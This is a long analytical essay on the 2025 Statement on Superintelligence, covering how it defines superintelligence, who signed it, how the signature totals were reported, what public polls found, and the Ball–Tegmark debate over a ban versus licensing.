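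The difference affects what a ban would cover. A ban based on the press release would start with systems not much more capable than AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. One based on the preamble would leave companies much more room to build AGI without going on to superintelligence. People saw the preamble when they signed, so its definition is the better one to treat as the Statement's. Neither text includes a test for whether a system meets its definition.

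Hardin also shortened the condition about scientists. The press release describes a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable", while the Statement requires scientists to agree that the technology will be safe. A superintelligence might be safe before most scientists were convinced of it, or they might all be convinced and be wrong. SpaceDaily printed the press release's version as if it came from the Statement.

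Reporters changed the threshold further. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* described superintelligence as "also known as AGI". SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described the signatories as opposing AGI throughout, so anyone who learned about the Statement there would have thought that Hinton and Bengio wanted a far broader ban than the one they had signed. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) referred to AI more intelligent than humans, without specifying by how much. Nolan instead raised the threshold to a machine that could outperform the whole of humanity at most cognitive tasks.

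The signatories were not much more consistent. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council, commented on AGI and did not mention superintelligence. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wrote that what big technology companies meant by "Superintelligence" was AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". He was mostly complaining about products that already existed. Stephen Fry, another actor, thought that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he were right, scientists could never agree that it was controllable, and the prohibition would be permanent. FLI's definition covers only ability, so it leaves open whether people could control such a machine.

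### Common knowledge, and how the demand differs from those of 2023

FLI said the Statement's purpose was to create "common knowledge" that a "growing number of experts and public figures" opposed rushing to build superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. Suppose most members of a parliament privately think superintelligence should wait, but each believes the others would laugh at the idea. None of them speaks, so none learns that the rest agree. A private survey would inform only the person who ran it. A public list of names could help the members, because each can read it and assume that the others have read it too.

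This also explains why FLI wanted celebrities. Prince Harry's signature adds nothing to the scientific case for a prohibition, but the headlines of Bloomberg Law, Nolan and Gizmodo named him, and people who read about him could learn that Hinton had signed. A list that only specialists had heard of would not have created much common knowledge outside their field. Tegmark told CBS News that the argument had until then been mostly "the nerds versus the nerds".

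FLI evidently borrowed the idea and some of the wording from the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction published in May 2023. Like FLI's statement, it came with a note that mentioned a "succinct statement below" and common knowledge of the "growing number of experts and public figures" who took some of AI's most severe risks seriously. In 2025 FLI asked them to support a prohibition on superintelligence, which is a good deal more to ask of an executive whose company is building it.

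FLI's 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause at the level of GPT-4, was more specific. The companies ignored it. By the time of the Statement, OpenAI had released GPT-4o and GPT-5, so stopping at GPT-4 would have meant withdrawing products that people used every day. The threshold of superintelligence was not outdated, because nobody claimed to have passed it.

In a newsletter after the launch, the Center for AI Safety described its own 2023 extinction warning as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk, and FLI's pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear timetable. It thought the new Statement did some of both, and thezvi, who had declined to sign the pause letter but signed the Statement, also placed it between the two. That is accurate for what each would have required laboratories to do immediately. The pause letter would have stopped the leading laboratories'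 next training runs, the extinction warning required nothing of anyone, and the Statement required nothing of a company unless it was about to build a superintelligence.

In the long run, though, the Statement is the most demanding of them. A laboratory could have obeyed the pause letter for six months and then resumed work toward superintelligence, while under the Statement it might never be allowed to. The Statement sets no deadline for governments to act, but a month earlier, AI researchers and others had used the UN General Assembly to ask governments for an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, as SpaceDaily noted.

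### The coalition

Hardin, thezvi and FLI's newsletter, Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, name these people among the signatories:

- **AI researchers:** Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao
- **Other laureates:** the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the Peace Prize in 2017
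- **National security:** Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama, and Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama
- **Politicians:** Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, Don Beyer, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, and seven former members of Congress from both parties
- **Religious figures:** the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI
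- **Conservative commentators:** Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck
- **Business people:** Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, and Richard Branson, founder of Virgin
- **Artists, writers and royalty:** Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Kate Bush, Grimes, will.i.am, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Prince Harry and Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex

Bannon's and Beck's signatures were more surprising than those of Bengio and Hinton, who had been warning about AI for years. Bannon had been Donald Trump's strategist, and both he and Beck had large audiences among Trump's supporters, but Trump's White House was trying to remove limits on AI development. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that David Sacks, who led the White House's AI policy, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before the statement. (The article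 discloses that FLI gives money to Transformer's publisher.) According to CBS News, FLI sought out Bannon and Beck to appeal to Trump's movement.

The administration could have dismissed the Statement as the work of its opponents if Rice and other Democrats had been the only signatories. Mullen had served presidents of both parties, and his signature made it harder to treat the subject as a celebrity cause. Moore's signature may have mattered as much as Bannon's, since Moore was among Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. Transformer took it as further evidence of strong concern on the religious right. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) likewise described growing unease among some of the president's most ardent supporters.

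None of this meant the government was about to change its position. Bannon and Beck held no office, and they could criticise AI companies without losing anything by it. The signatories had very different reasons for signing. Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, Robinson feared for the "foundations of our common humanity", and Gordon-Levitt was angry about advertising and chatbots that talk to children. They could all sign because the text is so short. Bannon and Rice would have found much to disagree about in a longer document that included a regulator and penalties.

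### Who signed from the AI companies

The heads of the leading American companies did not sign. Dupré's *Steves Unite* listed Altman, Suleyman, Amodei, Sacks and Musk among the notable absentees. FLI had nevertheless put remarks by all five on the Statement's website, Gizmodo reported, so a hasty visitor might have taken them for supporters. In one of these remarks, from 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

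Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect any of them to sign. He told CBS News that he sympathised with them because each was under pressure not to fall behind the others. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023 while quietly founding an AI company. Altman and Amodei had signed the extinction warning, but signing the Statement would have required Altman to call for a ban on what he had described four months earlier as his company's main business.

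In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) checked whether employees of eight companies had signed the statement. Its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, but none of these companies' leaders. One of the four at OpenAI was Leo Gao, according to Stephen's Lighthouse. FLI found no signatories at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, but its newsletter mentions researchers from Meta among the signatories. FLI counted only current staff, so these researchers may have left Meta before it checked, but it did not explain the discrepancy.

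The fifteen signatories are a tiny share of the staff of the three large laboratories. They are poor evidence of what the rest thought, because signing meant publicly asking for a ban on a project that their employer may be working towards. The most notable signatory from the industry was Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese AI developer Z.ai. Emad Mostaque, whom the Future of Life Institute also listed as an AI executive, signed too.

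Many more people in the industry signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a milder open letter of 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, Pachocki of OpenAI, Zhao of Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Asking for a way to slow development falls short of agreeing that their companies must not build superintelligence.

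### How many people signed

The number of signatures grew quickly at first. FLI has also published two larger, widely different totals, one of them undated.

| When | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025, at launch | More than 700 | SpaceDaily |
| 22 October | More than 800 | Nation Thailand |
| 22 October, morning in New York | More than 1,000 | Nolan |
| 22 October, later reports | More than 1,300 | Gizmodo |
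| 22 October, evening | More than 15,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Within days | 32,214 | thezvi |
| About a week after launch | More than 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| Around the end of October | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| 2026, late March or after | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute |
| Undated | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had gathered the first several hundred names before the launch, and then anyone could sign. Within days the Statement had more signatures than the pause letter, which has 31,810 according to *Open Letters*, a list on FLI's website.

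The figure of 134,015 comes from a page about FLI's open letters, which misdates the Statement to 22 September 2025. The lower figure, 71,390, comes from the Statement's own website, which doesn't say when the count was made. FLI does not appear to have explained the difference. The simplest explanation is that 71,390 is the older count, since it is not far above the total for late October 2025, and that people kept signing. If it is the newer count, FLI may have removed many invalid signatures. FLI says every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and review by a member of its vetting team.

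A parallel petition run by Ekō, a campaigning organisation, may also have contributed to the difference. On the day of the launch, plex (2025) remarked in a forum post, *Statement on Superintelligence*, that Ekō seemed to check signatures less strictly and that FLI seemed to add Ekō's signatures to its own total. The Statement's website lists 5,000 of the 71,390 signatures as Ekō's. If FLI included tens of thousands of Ekō signatures in the larger total but left them out of the smaller one, this difference in counting would account for most of the gap.

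## What the public was asked about superintelligence

The Statement calls for "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence, and FLI released a US opinion poll alongside it. According to Hardin's press release, the poll found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported "the current status quo of unregulated development". The question behind the 64% figure was about "Superhuman AI" and did not mention agreement among scientists.

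### The poll and its three figures

The polling firm Bryson Gillette Insights surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to the firm's report, Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents answered online, either after receiving a text message or as members of a panel. The firm weighted the answers to match the population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

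Respondents first read about "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and is close to what most people mean by AGI. They then read that Superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". That definition closely matches the one in the Statement's preamble, so Hardin could reasonably treat the answers as being about superintelligence.

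The description of Superhuman AI went beyond a definition and gave examples such as inventing new technologies, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI systems. It named Meta and OpenAI as companies that intended to build such AI, and added that many researchers thought it could follow Expert-level AI within months or even weeks. It also said that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. The description was reasonably balanced, but few Americans would have had all this information in mind if they had been asked without it.

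The table shows how people thought superhuman AI should be developed. Transformer reported the first two figures separately, and the 5% comes from the Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The two figures marked "about" were calculated by subtraction.

| View of Superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
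| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| "Ambiguous", in the pollster's term | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| None of these, presumably unsure | About 4% |

The 64% adds together two quite different opinions from the first two rows. Roughly a third of adults took a position like the Statement's, supporting a ban that could be lifted. Nearly another third wanted no superhuman AI at all, however safe. Fortune (2025) reported that 64% wanted to wait until superintelligence was "provably safe and controllable", but that figure includes the people who would not accept it even then.

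People were less strict about Expert-level AI. 17% said it should never be developed, 40% wanted a halt until developers had shown it to be safe and controllable, 22% gave ambiguous answers, and 17% were content for development to go ahead.

The 73% comes from a different kind of question, in which Bryson Gillette listed several approaches to developing advanced AI and asked people how much they supported or opposed each one. "Slow, heavily regulated" development got 73% support and 12% opposition, so about 15% were neutral or unsure. About as many people supported regulating advanced AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. An "immediate pause" until developers had proved the technology safe got 64% support, a separate result from the other 64%.

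People could support as many approaches as they liked. Heavily regulated development had 73% support and an immediate pause had 64%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both. Those two are compatible if the pause comes first. It is harder to explain why at least a few people who work in AI supported both heavy regulation, the approach they supported most, and "unrestricted development", which 52% of them supported. People often agree with whatever a pollster proposes, which is a reason to trust the first question, where they had to choose, more than these ratings.

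### Where Tegmark's 95% came from

Tegmark said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He evidently got this figure by subtracting the 5% who wanted it developed as quickly as possible from 100%.

Tegmark's 95% is the share of respondents who did not choose the fastest option, which doesn't mean they all opposed a race. It includes the about 11% of the sample who thought companies should develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. These respondents were content for OpenAI and Meta to build it much as they would any other product, and companies normally compete to release products first. The 95% also includes the 16% who were ambiguous and the about 4% who seem to have been unsure, none of whom had taken a side.

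Tegmark's sentence is true if "don't want" means only that people did not ask for a race, but most readers would take it to mean that they oppose one. The poll supports that reading for the 64% who want developers to wait for proof of safety or never to start, since they cannot also want developers to race. This is still a large majority, and Tegmark could have used it to make his point.

Hardin's description of the 5% as the only supporters of the status quo has a similar problem. Companies were developing advanced AI through more or less normal business processes in October 2025, so the people who chose that option should also count as supporters of the status quo. Together the two groups make up 16%.

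The ratings also suggest that the real figure is above 5%. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do, and 15% scored low. Of those low scorers, 39% supported unrestricted development when they rated it on its own. These supporters alone make up about 6% of the whole sample.

People who scored higher on the pollster's test of AI knowledge were more cautious. Among high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI to be developed only once it was confirmed safe, or never, compared with 49% of low scorers. But people who described themselves as experts were among the most likely to support unrestricted development.

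### Whether the word matters

Every respondent read the term "Superhuman AI", so the poll cannot show whether "superintelligence" would have produced different answers. To find out, a pollster would have to randomly assign respondents one of the two terms, keep the description the same, and compare the answers.

The Center for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford, tested the effect of wording using more familiar terms. It asked people whether they agreed that "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed. It found that the term made no difference to the answers, even after allowing for people who said they didn't know. But "robots" and "AI" are both everyday words, and almost anyone can agree that a technology needs careful management. The result is therefore weak evidence about "superintelligence", "AGI", "smarter-than-human AI" or "frontier AI". It isn't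 clear that anyone has run the experiment with those labels.

Polls about pausing AI research give better evidence on the wording of a whole question. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans in several ways about a pause on some AI research, and 58–61% were in favour and 19–23% against. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked 2,444 adults a similar question in what it considered more neutral language. It estimated that 51% would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Support was seven to ten points lower than in YouGov's results, but still twice as large as opposition.

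Professional pollsters tend to avoid technical words. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that Pew would not use a term like "algorithmic bias" with the general public. She also said that when Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, the share who choose it can reach the high teens or low twenties in percentage terms. Only about 4% of FLI's respondents seem to have been unsure about superhuman AI, even though it is much further from daily life than most of Pew's subjects. Perhaps the long description helped people make up their minds, or the undecided ended up in the "ambiguous" group.

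In FLI's earlier *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked visitors to its website whether they wanted superintelligent AI to exist, explaining that this meant a general intelligence well above the human level. When he wrote up the answers, 14,866 people had taken the survey, but they had mostly found it through their interest in his new book, so they did not represent the public. FLI said its 2025 poll was, to its knowledge, the first large public survey of American attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence. For AGI at least, this overlooks Zhang (2019), who found mixed support in the United States for developing "high-level machine intelligence".

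### What independent pollsters found

FLI campaigns on this subject and paid for its own poll, so independent polls are a useful check on its results. Most pollsters ask about AI in general or "powerful" AI, not superintelligence, and their most comparable questions are about how fast AI should be developed.

The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In February, Pew had found almost the same share, 63%, who thought AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research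 Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose, while 19% called the pace about right and 2% called it too slow.

Other pollsters asked people to choose between two approaches. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll on whether businesses should get AI right even if progress is slower, or move fast and risk mistakes. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

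| Poll | Choices | Most cautious choice | Fastest choice | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Two | 77% | 23% | The Daily Beast |
| FLI, autumn 2025, superhuman AI | Several, from "never" to "as quickly as possible" | 30% | 5% | Future of Life Institute |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Two | About 80% | About 20% | Fox News |
| Pew, February 2026 | Three, and "not sure" | 63% | 2% | Pew Research Center |
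| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Three | 64% | 8% | Labow |

Support for the fastest option was highest when polls offered only two. About a fifth of Americans choose speed over caution when those are the only choices, but most of them choose something milder if a poll offers it, which is partly why FLI's figure is only 5%. Support for the most cautious option also falls when there is a milder alternative. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated got 30%, and slowing down got 47%. FLI had found 64% support for an immediate pause a year earlier, but its respondents didn't have to choose between a pause and a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development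 but not to stop it.

These questions are about the AI that companies were building in 2026. A person could want that work to continue at a slower pace and still want nobody ever to build superintelligence, so Quinnipiac's 30% doesn't refute FLI's 64%.

On regulation, FLI's 73% is lower than the 86% Quinnipiac found in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% against. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

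Quinnipiac also found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concluded from this that most Americans believe there is such a risk. This slightly overstates the result, because 35% of the sample were only "somewhat" concerned about something that could "potentially" happen. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

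Roser's article for Our World in Data compares five surveys from 2026, and its main conclusion is more secure. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive, though the margins depended on which answers were offered. Pew let people answer "equally concerned and excited", and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac's March poll asked whether AI would do more harm or good, with no such middle answer, and 34% expected more good.

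He included only surveys that recruit people at random and excluded opt-in surveys, whose members sign themselves up. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, and 3% agreed. Bryson Gillette wrote that it had selected all of FLI's respondents at random, but it did not say whether the members of its panel had originally signed themselves up. If they had, the 2.2-point margin of error would be too small.

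One poll question came closer to the Statement's demand. In September 2026 the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal in Congress to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and over two-thirds agreed with it, Common Dreams reported. Because the proposal combined two measures, this figure doesn't show how many people would support the ban alone.

### What "public buy-in" could mean in a poll

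The Statement does not define buy-in, but Bryson Gillette did. It counted people as "bought in" if they wanted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. By this measure, 16% of Americans had bought in to superhuman AI in autumn 2025, which is not strong support. Opinion about AI in general has since become slightly worse. The share of people more concerned than excited rose from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

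But that 16% measures support under current conditions, and the Statement concerns a future in which scientists agree that superintelligence will be safe. If that agreement satisfied everyone who had made safety their condition, the 34% would join the 16%, and exactly half of adults would support development. The ambiguous group could raise this to 66%. The 30% who said "never" would still be opposed unless they changed their minds. On these figures, solving the technical problem completely might produce only a bare majority, and whether that is "strong" buy-in is a political judgement.

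The answer would also depend on which public the pollsters asked. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). That poll was about AI in general, and people who like chatbots may not want a superintelligence. Still, a worldwide poll on superintelligence could have quite different results from an American one, and an American government would have little reason to treat the worldwide result as binding.

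Anyone who wanted to use polls to decide when to lift the prohibition would have to settle beforehand what question to ask, whom to ask, and what share of them must agree. Otherwise a company could run a poll with two possible answers, a campaigner could run one with five, and each could truthfully report that the public was on its side.

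## The dispute over calling for a prohibition

Dean Ball objected to the Statement almost as soon as FLI published it. He had helped write the government's AI Action Plan as a senior policy adviser in Trump's White House, and had since moved to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Ball called the Statement counterproductive and silly, and said that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

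Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and described the Statement as a "Stop AI" letter. The text doesn't support this reading, since it leaves companies free to build anything short of superintelligence. Krishnan had said he did not expect even AGI soon. Mowshowitz pointed out that, if Krishnan was right, a ban on something well beyond AGI would have stopped very little for years. "Stop AI" makes more sense as a prediction about how officials would enforce the ban. Nobody can be certain beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligence, so a cautious regulator might also stop a good deal of ordinary AI.

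By contrast, The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* attributed to the whole group Stuart Russell's milder reading, that the call was not for a ban "in the usual sense".

### Whether a law could define superintelligence

Ball and Max Tegmark debated the proposed ban on the podcast Doom Debates before the end of 2025. In the episode, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, the host, Shapira, first asked whether to ban superintelligence on the Statement's terms. Ball replied that a ban has to be a law and that a law has to define what it forbids. He expected any definition of superintelligence to cover systems that most people would want.

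Ball imagined a system that had largely solved mathematics and had compressed a century of progress in some sciences into five or ten years. It would reason about law and write software better than anyone, and speed up AI research. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 without posing the risks that worried Tegmark. He feared that legislators would in practice ban whatever was two generations ahead, so that GPT-6 would be legal and GPT-7 would not.

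AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November. Ball's example is now easy to imagine, though much of mathematics is still open.

The proofs partly support Ball's objection. A law that treated superhuman mathematics as the mark of superintelligence would have prevented them, and it's hard to see what anyone would have gained. But the Statement's definition would not have prevented them, because it covers only systems that far outperform everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks, so Ball's objection applies more to a carelessly drafted statute than to the Statement. He was right to expect careless drafting, though. The 2026 bill that Sanders and Casar summarize in *The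 Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers systems that merely match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks".

The proofs support Tegmark on timing. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Ball said that safety standards for general AI models should grow gradually out of experience with the technology over the next decade or more. When Tegmark asked whether the standards might come after superintelligence, Ball agreed that they might. Faster progress makes this more likely. Ball's hypothetical system also speeds up AI research, which is the ability that I. J. Good expected to start an intelligence explosion, and Tegmark would not have counted it among the harmless benefits.

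Tegmark responded to the drafting problem by arguing that nobody needs to define superintelligence. A law could name the harms that society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government, and require companies to show that their systems won't cause them. His example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against medicines that cause babies to be born without arms or legs would not have covered the next drug, which might damage the kidneys. Regulators instead require companies to measure all side effects, and independent experts weigh them against the benefits.

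Tegmark said that thalidomide had harmed more than a hundred thousand American babies, a figure that is far too high. The United States mostly escaped the disaster because a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve the drug without better evidence, which supports his argument better than his own account does.

He also thought people exaggerated how vague the terms were. He had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which scored GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. The paper is progress towards a test for AGI, but a legislator trying to ban superintelligence would need a scale that continued past 100%.

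Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, denied that any such scale was possible. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, written in July 2026, he compared intelligence to beauty or virtue, which people can judge but not calculate. He was responding to a proposed treaty and asked what exactly it would ban. Since no test separates today's systems from superintelligent ones, he argued, the only effective ban would stop all related research and withdraw the leading products from sale. This goes too far, because companies and governments already test whether models can find software flaws or help with weapons without first settling what intelligence is. The same kind of test could cover the harms on Tegmark's list.

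### Prohibition or licensing

Ball said Tegmark had described a licensing regime, which was largely right. The signatories asked for development to stop until scientists broadly agreed and the public consented. Under Tegmark's standards, an agency would instead judge one product at a time, and the public would have no separate say. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with a single light requirement, a quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the government. Companies would have to make that case before launching the system, whereas the Statement calls for a ban on developing it. In his closing remarks, Ball noted that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the Statement itself.

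Ball also opposed a licensing regime. He said that aviation regulators check positive claims about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than requiring proof that the plane will never crash. He could not see what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. He thought an agency responsible for such a system would need either very broad or very narrow powers, and he expected politics to make them broad. He would not much mind if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because all nine justices would vote no. But a panel of unions and other interested groups might also ask whether the model would eliminate jobs, and block a system that did a lot of good.

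Ball used the FDA as an example of how regulation can become outdated and hard to change. The agency approves drugs by testing them on large groups and averaging the results, which made sense when doctors thought of a disease as one thing. Many diseases now look different in each patient, but an industry has grown up around the old trials and resists changing them. When Tegmark asked whether he would close the FDA, Ball said he would reform it. That answer weakens his case a little, since it implies that a badly designed regulator can still be better than none.

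Ball would rely mostly on liability, which lets people who are harmed sue the company. When Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were extinct, Ball conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst cases. Even a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage would bankrupt OpenAI and leave most victims uncompensated. For such cases he preferred controls at physical bottlenecks, such as having companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences, a policy he had worked on in government. Such controls are a good answer to the risk that someone uses AI to make a virus, but they do much less about a system that escapes its developer's control, which Tegmark thought more important and Ball thought very unlikely.

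FLI has moved further towards licensing since the debate. In September 2026 its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, proposed allowing companies to develop more intelligent, general and autonomous systems "only if and when their developers can demonstrate with high assurance" to an independent authority that they can control them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, quoted this approvingly in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He opposed the Sanders-Casar bill because it would be permanent and would bind only the United States. He preferred Aguirre's wording because it gives companies a standard to meet.

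Aguirre's version closes the gap that Ball found, since it applies to development as well as release and doesn't depend on a definition of superintelligence. But it sets the threshold at the current frontier, so the leading companies would need permission for their next models, which the Statement would let them build. His version is more precise than the Statement but also more restrictive, at least for now, and Krishnan's phrase "Stop AI" describes it better than it described the Statement.

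### Who would do the research

A prohibition that can be lifted requires someone to determine when to lift it. Ball thought that researchers could do this only by building large parts of a superintelligence in a restricted setting, and that governments would let only an approved group try. That group would then control the most powerful technology in the world, either as a monopoly or as part of a "global governmental cartel".

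When Shapira asked for his nightmare scenario, Ball named tyranny rather than losing a race with China. He pictured something like the Middle Ages, with a small group controlling a tool of violence, a protected class living off its legal privileges, and a large underclass with little control over their own lives. He thought licensing made this substantially more likely.

In the first few days, Ball wrote that "until proven safe" was what concerned him, and that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said nobody should ever build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the signatory who used to work at OpenAI, was surprised because he had assumed that FLI included the condition as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz was also surprised and doubted that Ball would really have kept quiet. But Ball's preference fits the worry about monopoly, because a permanent ban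 would not require an official laboratory to study how to build superintelligence.

Marcus had the opposite complaint about the 2026 bill, which he disliked for being permanent.

Mowshowitz thought Ball and Krishnan had offered only two choices, building superintelligence as soon as possible or accepting a global organisation with unchecked power, and he believed there were others. Another participant, Simeon, observed that governments ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power, and thought Ball had imagined an unusually bad way to impose a ban. They showed that Ball had assumed his conclusion, but because neither described a third option in detail, they did not show that it was wrong.

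Some supporters of a ban want a global body. Two months before the Statement, Scher (2025) proposed an international organisation to monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research. His paper, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, drew on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The organisation would have a lot of power, but it would not be the cartel Ball feared, because it would inspect other people's computers without building a superintelligence of its own, much as nuclear inspectors have no bombs. Such a cartel becomes likely only if governments decide that somebody should build superintelligence.

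Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak was answering Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who had called for a pause. OpenAI's founders had said much the same as Hodak in 2023. How much surveillance a ban would take depends on how many computers a dangerous project needs. A few enormous data centres are easy to watch, but if researchers learned to do the same work on ordinary machines, a ban would need surveillance closer to what Hodak described.

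Leaving companies alone could also concentrate power. Tegmark said that people from Steve Bannon to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders feared a world in which superintelligence left workers dependent on handouts. Ball shares some of this concern, and told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he worried about dangerous imbalances of power if AI companies came to be worth $50 trillion. He needs to show that a ban would make this danger worse, and the debate did not settle whether it would.

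### Calling for a goal without a plan

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known blogger, defended the Statement for omitting details. As thezvi recounts, he argued that people can first declare what they value, which shows others how many of them care, and then work out specific plans. He also questioned Ball's assumptions about what the plan would be, and asked why even that plan would be worse than doing nothing. Alexander drew an analogy with the abolition of slavery, which Ball accepted made some sense.

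Tegmark argued that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". On the podcast he made the same argument about child pornography, where a broad consensus came first and experts then settled questions such as the age limit. He said the Statement's vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". He thought that if the Statement showed that most people did not want an uncontrolled race, politicians would have a reason to sit down with people like Ball and draft a law.

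Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about what intelligence and superintelligence are. Mowshowitz granted the first point but didn't see why it mattered. It matters because opponents of child labour could be confident that an acceptable law was possible before writing one, since inspectors can visit a factory and see children working. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and Ball doubts that any version of this ban would be acceptable. The analogy shows that it can be reasonable to call for a goal without a plan, but not that a good plan exists.

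Ball faces the same difficulty, since he would have to rule out every possible version of the ban and he criticised only a few. He preferred incremental work to improve outcomes. Mowshowitz supported such work, but didn't expect it to be enough and saw no reason why it should stop people from stating a larger goal.

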